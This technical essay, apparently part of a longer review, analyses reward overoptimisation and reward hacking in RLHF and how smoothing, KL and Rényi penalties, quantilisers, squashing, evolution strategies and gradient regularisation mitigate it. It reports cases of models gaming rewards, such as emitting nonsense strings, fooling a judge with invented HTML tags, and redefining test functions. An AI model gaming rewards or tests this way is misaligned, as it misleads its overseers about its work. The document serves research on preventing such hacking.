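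The argument holds for learned rewards, but it doesn't show that approximation is harmless in general. In the example with a tall narrow peak and a wide hill, the wide hill wrongly scored higher than the peak after averaging, even though the written objective was known at every point and no extrapolation was needed. An approximation that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the objective everywhere does little harm only when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the differences that matter, and $\varepsilon$ is not small when averaging flattens a narrow peak.

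*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a solvable model that uses a reward function to choose among several sampled answers, with a temperature that sets how random the choice is. In this model, the error was lowest when the proxy reward was shifted slightly away from the true one, and the best shift grew with the temperature.

### Rising, then falling

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a proxy. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels. The experiment therefore measures only the smoothing gap and, as they acknowledge, leaves out the error from the mismatch between labels and human intent.

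They measured how far a policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the initial policy, the average log ratio of new to old probabilities:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

For best-of-n sampling, $K$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

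The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Beyond that, picking from more samples lowers the gold score of the chosen response. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

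Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Policy size had little effect on where the gold score peaked, which was at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses outside the range the proxy was trained on, as in the example of answer length. This interpretation fits the generalisation argument. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would also select for high noise. With equal variances for reward and noise, only half of the apparent gain would be real. But the gold reward would still rise with the proxy, so such noise can't explain the fall.

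If that is right, fresh labels on the new policy's responses should help. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model in each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Retraining the reward model removes part of the $\beta$ term but does not change the loss from noise.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted there too, with half the error of a quadratic in $K$, so the rise and fall doesn't require an explicit reward model.

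Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation $s$. A policy with a divergence budget of $K$ that learns from $M$ comparisons can then gain at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

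where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget much above $\log(pM)$ therefore gains nothing and risks exploiting errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the data limit by about 8%.

This theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so labels give no information about responses that nobody compared. Smooth interpolation therefore has no benefit, and the outcome depends on how many good responses the comparisons cover.

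Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score for each value. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this is strong evidence for a logarithm but not for its square root. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm when the labels were noiseless.

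### When no proxy is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In Aouad and colleagues' summary of the result, this condition is very restrictive because, apart from trivial cases, the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

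A proxy reward can rank every individual response correctly and still be hackable, because policies can mix responses. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both. Switching to B every time raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.5.

By this standard, potential-based shaping is safe whenever it adds the same constant to every policy's value, but averaging over nearby points is almost never safe. Smoothing the rippled hill kept the best choice in place but still changed the order of worse choices. The definition is therefore too strict for deciding whether to smooth. In the example with three responses, a perfect optimiser of the proxy would still choose A, and the harm arises only during training or if training stops early.

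In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They prove, however, that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under those conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This is a worst-case counterpart to the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves, where some optimisation is also better than none or too much.

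### Rare but enormous errors

A limit on divergence protects the true utility only if extreme errors are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if, under the initial policy, the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Suppose the probability that the reward model's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$ for $t \ge 1$. A policy could make errors above one million happen once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, because $10^{-5} \times 10^6 = 10$, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. At larger $t$, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the probability falls as $e^{-t}$ instead, a gain of 10 by this method requires a KL divergence of about 10, however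 large $t$ is.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the initial policy. If the true utility is light-tailed, these policies achieve no more of it than the initial policy does. If the utility and the proxy's error are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility is unbounded, weakening the penalty on divergence raises the true utility without limit.

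Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of randomly sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for texts with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best text it found in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 units of divergence for a gain of about 0.02. This is reassuring for those two models, but a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error, and they expect that errors in practice are not independent of the true utility. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works.

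*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty, the *Rényi divergence*, which is much larger than KL when rare responses become common. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio under the initial policy. In the example with tail $1/t^3$, the change with a KL penalty of 0.0003 has a Rényi penalty of about 18. The paper proves that a fixed cap on the Rényi divergence prevents the reward from growing without limit if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^a}$ for some $a > 0$. This condition excludes power laws such as $1/t^3$.

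### Optimising less hard, and squashing the score

Divergence penalties are easy to confuse with smoothing because both restrain an optimiser. Smoothing replaces each score with one that depends on nearby scores. A divergence penalty leaves the scores alone and charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. For a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

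The answer-length example shows how smoothing and the penalty differ. Averaging the reward model $4x$ over nearby lengths gives exactly $4x$ at any smoothing width, so smoothing doesn't reduce the error. Suppose the initial policy's answers average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 50 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Their average quality is 4.75. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the trained policy averages 300 words and a quality of 8.75, the most that any penalty can achieve here. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it averages 1,100 words and a quality of about −55. The penalty works very well at the right strength, but that strength can't be determined from the reward model.

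A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation by sampling at random from the top fraction $q$ of the initial policy's responses, ranked by the proxy. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable as before, so an average error of $\varepsilon$ can grow to at most $\varepsilon/q$. In the example, the top 10% of answers average about 190 words and a quality of 7.7. The top millionth average only about 350 words and a quality of 8.8, because the initial policy almost never produces anything much longer. The protection depends on the initial policy being safe, and sampling from the top millionth takes a lot of compute.

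Early stopping is cruder than a KL penalty but may work as well. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training earlier would, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Another approach is to correct the reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses instead of keeping the policy away from them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it doesn't overrate such responses. With the ordinary reward model, policies trained without a KL penalty did much worse than those trained with one. The paper reports that the pessimistic model made the penalty unnecessary.

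*Squashing* passes each score through a bounded, S-shaped function, such as $1/(1 + e^{-r})$. Fu and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Squashing doesn't use neighbouring scores or change the order of responses, so every false peak in the reward model is still a peak, but it changes how much the policy gains by climbing one. If we centre the function on the initial policy's average score of 4, a 300-word answer gets 0.9997 and a 1,000-word answer gets almost exactly 1. A weak penalty is then enough to outweigh the difference. Xu's power transform does the reverse, stretching the top of the landscape to make the highest peak stand out.

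Kwa and colleagues note that bounding each response's score also rules out the heavy-tailed failure, because no single response can receive an enormous score. They warn against bounding the *average* score instead. Once the average is near its ceiling, almost all the remaining reward comes from reducing the policy's divergence from the initial policy. A policy can do that by getting its high average from a few responses with extreme scoring errors and otherwise copying the initial policy.

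Squashing reduces the differences between good responses, so the reward variance falls as the policy improves, and Razin and colleagues' theorem then implies slow progress. Squashing has no effect on best-of-n sampling, because the same response still has the highest score.

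## Whether smoothing protects against reward hacking

Divergence penalties and squashing limit how much an optimiser can gain from errors in a reward. Smoothing might make the errors harder to find in the first place. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A reward hack works only if the policy gets the details right, so it sits on a narrow peak of the written objective.
2. The intended behaviour still works after small changes to the policy, so it sits on a broad hill.
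3. Averaging lowers narrow peaks more than broad hills.
4. An optimiser that climbs the averaged objective therefore reaches the intended behaviour, even if the hack has the higher written score.

The shrinkage rule proves the third step for bell-shaped peaks. In the two-peak example, suppose the peak of height 10 and width 0.1 is a hack and the hill of height 6 and width 1 is honest work. Averaging with $\sigma = 0.2$ ranks the honest work above the hack. This protection comes entirely from the smoothing gap, because a smoothed objective that matched the original exactly would still rank the hack first.

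The fourth step depends on the peaks' heights and the number of dimensions as well as their widths. If the hack scored 100, no amount of averaging in one dimension would put honest work ahead, because heavy averaging ranks peaks by volume, which in one dimension is height times width, and $100 \times 0.1$ is more than $6 \times 1$. In ten dimensions the hack's volume is negligible, and a $\sigma$ of about 0.09 is enough to put honest work ahead.

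Mathematics can't settle the first two steps, which are claims about what hacks and honest solutions are like.

### A reward for short answers

The experiment most directly relevant to the argument is in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025). They used evolution strategies to train all the parameters of language models as large as 14 billion parameters, with only 30 perturbed copies per round. On Countdown, a puzzle where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, the method beat every reinforcement learning baseline on all seven models tested. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct reached 66.8% accuracy, against 57.5% with the best baseline.

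They then trained the same model to give shorter answers. The reward measured conciseness but did not directly measure correctness, a deliberate specification gap. The training set had two prompts, a sum (3 + 5) and a question about whether penguins can fly. The test set had eight other short questions. They ran evolution strategies at three noise widths with no penalty for diverging from the original model. They ran GRPO both without this penalty and with it at ten weights from 0.01 to 1. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 rounds with different random seeds.

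GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols when trained with no penalty or the weakest penalty, but evolution strategies never did. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for the settings with an average reward above 0.85.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
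| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

These averages leave out the hacked runs, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs without reward hacking. That may be why the divergence looks lower without a penalty than with one.

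Evolution strategies reached at least as high a reward as GRPO, so weaker optimisation doesn't explain the difference in hacking. But the sample is small. Twelve runs without a hack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hacking rate of up to about 22%, and all twelve used the same two prompts.

Qiu and colleagues explain the result with the narrow-hack argument. Evolution strategies optimise a whole distribution of solutions, and a hacked solution usually has few good solutions around it. In the revised version of February 2026, they still call smoothing a possible hypothesis and write that direct evidence for it "still needs to be obtained". In their impact statement, however, they call the method "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking", citing this experiment and the work of Lehman and colleagues. Lehman's group measured how well a walking policy withstands parameter noise,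 rather than its susceptibility to reward hacking.

A direct test would need little compute. An experimenter could take a GRPO model that has learned to produce nonsense, add noise of width 0.001 to its parameters, and measure the reward again. If most of the perturbed copies still produced short nonsense, the hack would occupy a broad region of parameter space, and averaging could not explain why evolution strategies avoided it.

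### Other explanations for the result

The two methods also differ in how they generate answers. GRPO samples each *token*, a word or piece of a word, at random. If a nonsense reply has a 1% chance, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 30 samples contains it, and GRPO can then reinforce it. Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy always took the most probable token, so a perturbed copy produced nonsense only if the noise had made the nonsense tokens the most probable. The researchers mention this as a reason why randomness at every token encourages hacking. Always taking the most probable token would protect a model even if the hack were a broad hill in the reward landscape, but only while the hack remained improbable.

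The forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* instead attributes the result to the model naturally staying close to the original. If low divergence is the explanation, the width of the peak is irrelevant. The runs with $\sigma = 0.0015$ are some evidence against this, since they moved about as far as the well-behaved GRPO runs without a penalty. A proper comparison would need the divergence of the hacked runs, which the averages omit.

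Evolution strategies also don't always keep divergence low. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in sequence. On the first task, Countdown, the model diverged by 0.21 with evolution strategies and 0.38 with GRPO. But later, training on mathematics changed its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. Across three seeds, the average change on other tasks was 53% of the change on the trained task with evolution strategies and 23% with GRPO, though the figure for evolution strategies varied a lot between seeds.

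Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the original. A model can lose them when training changes its behaviour outside the trained task. Hoy and colleagues found mixed results on two tests of such changes, neither of which measures guardrails. After training on all four tasks, their evolution strategies model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

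### Noise in four billion dimensions

Hoy and colleagues also measured how far each method had moved the parameters. After the first task, the distance was 87.28 with evolution strategies and 1.00 with GRPO. They explain the difference as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space barely affect the reward, so the updates along them are pure sampling noise, and the distance grows as

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

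where $\alpha$ is the step size, $d$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of rounds and $N$ the number of perturbed copies. With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $T = 100$, $N = 30$) and $d$ equal to 4 billion, the formula gives about 87. After 400 rounds it gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.00. Almost all of the movement was therefore drift, with a small useful component that raised the accuracy.

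The solutions found by evolution strategies and GRPO are far apart, but when Hoy and colleagues moved in a straight line from one to the other, accuracy did not collapse anywhere on the way. On these tasks, then, averaging does not seem to have led evolution strategies to a different peak from GRPO's. The tasks have checkable answers and no known hack, so this doesn't refute the narrow-hack argument, but it removes one reason to assume that the two methods generally find different kinds of solution.

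The same figures show how fragile a hack must be for this much noise to erase it. Along any single direction the noise has a width of only 0.0015, while GRPO's whole journey covered a distance of about 1. Suppose a hack has a width of 1 in $k$ directions and doesn't depend on the others. The shrinkage rule then multiplies its height by about

$$e^{-k\sigma^2/2}$$

Smoothing would remove 63% of the hack's height only if the hack were sensitive to about 900,000 directions. This is possible, since that is only 0.02% of the model's parameters. But the argument also requires honest solutions to be sensitive to far fewer directions than hacks are, and testing that requires measuring peak widths.

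Researchers dispute whether evolution strategies find broad solutions in language models. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) claim in *ESSAM* that the ordinary version tends towards sharp optima, which they say explains its weaker results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their method adds *sharpness-aware* training. In each round it estimates the uphill direction, takes a trial step downhill, draws a second population there, and applies the resulting update to the original parameters. Average accuracy across their models rose from 75.97% to 78.27%, close to GRPO's 78.34%.

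A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the earlier solutions were sharp. Lehman and colleagues did find broad solutions by direct measurement, but in a far smaller network. In theory, evolution strategies climb the averaged landscape *on average*, but an estimate from 30 copies in billions of dimensions can be far from the average in any one round.

### Hacks that aren't sharp

The post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* bases a training method on the first step of the argument, the premise that when an agent hacks a reward for generated text, it has entered a sharp region, where its policy scores much higher than similar policies do.

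A more capable agent might find hacks that aren't sharp. One reply is that a hack's shape depends only on the difference between the reward function and the intended goal, which capability can't change. This holds for the landscape over outputs, because the reward for a given output is the same for every agent. But smoothing with parameter noise averages over a network's parameters, and that landscape also depends on how the network turns parameters into outputs.

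In Wong and colleagues' experiment, a model can pass programming problems by redefining the function that runs the tests. Suppose a weak model's override works in 10% of slightly perturbed copies, because the rest make a mistake in the code. A stronger model corrects the mistake, so its override works in 95%. If an honest solution passes in 70% of copies in both cases, averaging favours the honest solution in the weak model and the hack in the strong one, although the reward function hasn't changed. Capability can make honest solutions more robust too, so the outcome depends on whether it increases their robustness more than that of hacks.

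The argument can also fail on a fixed landscape if the search improves. Suppose 1% of all hacks are broad. An optimiser that finds 10 independently chosen hacks has about a 10% chance of finding at least one broad one. If it finds 500, the chance is above 99%. Smoothing then filters out the narrow hacks but leaves the broad ones to compete with honest work.

### When the hack is the broad hill

Smoothing can introduce bad behaviour even when the designers wrote the right objective. Suppose the labels in the two-peak example are swapped, so that the narrow peak of height 10 is a correct answer and the wide hill of height 6 is flattery. The correct answer scores higher under the written objective, but averaging with $\sigma = 0.2$ makes flattery score higher.

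A reward hack can be less sensitive to small changes than the intended solution. One wrong step can make a proof fail, whereas a compliment works in many different wordings. A padded answer stays long if the model's parameters change a little. The racing boat that circled for points kept scoring well through fires and collisions, so its strategy doesn't seem to have depended on every detail.

Even in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the hack looks broad if we count the outputs that achieve it. For the prompt "3 + 5 =", any one-character reply is as short as "8", and nearly all such replies are wrong. If sensible answers still occupy the broader region in *parameter* space, this is probably because the model had already learned to answer sensibly before this training began, and slight random changes to its parameters leave most of that ability intact. The protection would then come largely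 from the starting point, and a model that already tended to flatter might keep doing so for the same reason.

Smoothing can also undo a fix for reward hacking. Designers who discover a hack may add a penalty for that exact behaviour, which creates a narrow pit in the landscape. Smoothing averages the pit with the higher values around it, which can remove almost all of the penalty.

Methods that preserve narrow peaks under averaging also preserve narrow reward hacks. A power transform can make the tall peak the best choice again, whether that peak is a correct answer or an exploit. Graduated optimisation instead favours the wide hill on this landscape. The score doesn't indicate which peak the designers intended, so no transformation of the score alone can favour the intended solutions in general.

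### Penalising steep ground

Some methods look for flat optima without averaging. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a penalty for steepness from the expected reward $J$:

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, not the discount factor. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, so the penalty lowers the sides of the peak but not the top. On the two-peak landscape with $\gamma = 0.01$, a climber that approaches the narrow peak from outside stops about 0.32 from its centre, because any closer the penalty would rise faster than the reward. A climber that starts within about 0.1 of the centre still reaches the top. Averaging does lower the top, so with enough averaging the climber ends up on the wide hill wherever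 it starts.

Ackermann and colleagues connect steepness to error by assuming that the true reward changes gradually, by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two responses. If the reward model's scores for two responses within a distance $\delta$ differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is above $L\delta$, then part of the difference must be error. They prove that the reward model's prediction loss on comparisons exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

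$$2\left[g(K) - g(L\delta)\right]^2 P, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. They also show that a flat optimum in parameter space limits $P$, provided that the policy adds Gaussian noise to continuous actions and the learned reward is smooth. Language models choose from discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. The paper acknowledges both problems and relies on experiments for language models.

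In the clearest of these, small models were trained to solve GSM8K problems with another language model as the judge. The judge could see the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the models learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows the percentage of test problems they solved correctly. The last two columns are for models trained with a rule that checks the answer exactly, instead of the judge.

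| Training | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

This is better evidence than the experiment on short answers because it measures the intended goal exactly and the hacking did obvious damage. The gradient penalty prevented most of that damage and clearly beat the KL penalty. But the judge still fell short of the rule by 15 and 8 points, and some of that shortfall may come from ordinary mistakes by the judge.

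Ackermann and colleagues also trained models to summarise posts with a KL penalty, regularly resetting its reference point to the current policy. Between resets, the gradient, the sharpness of the solution and the reward model's error fell together, as the theory predicts. The share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model, but the strongest model in the comparison did no better with resets (82.0%) than without (82.5%).

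On a dataset of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate was 59.2% with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The gradient penalty's advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. GPT-4.1-Nano both provided the training preferences and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the method controls the reward model's errors in copying that judge. Responses that exploited the judge's own flaws would still raise the win rate.

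The theory shows that steepness implies error, but error can also occur where the landscape is flat. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty may favour flat but incorrect optima and could even cause hacking, though they didn't observe this. The answer-length example shows a milder form of the problem. If the policy's only parameter is its average length $x$, the reward $4x$ has a slope of 4 everywhere, so the penalty is the same at every length and the policy keeps writing longer answers.

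In the judge experiment, the gradient grew as hacking began, which suggests that a growing gradient could serve as a warning sign. But the gradient nearly vanishes when all of a policy's likely responses get the same score, as happens when a model has settled on a trick that always fools the judge. A small gradient late in training therefore does not prove that the model isn't hacking.
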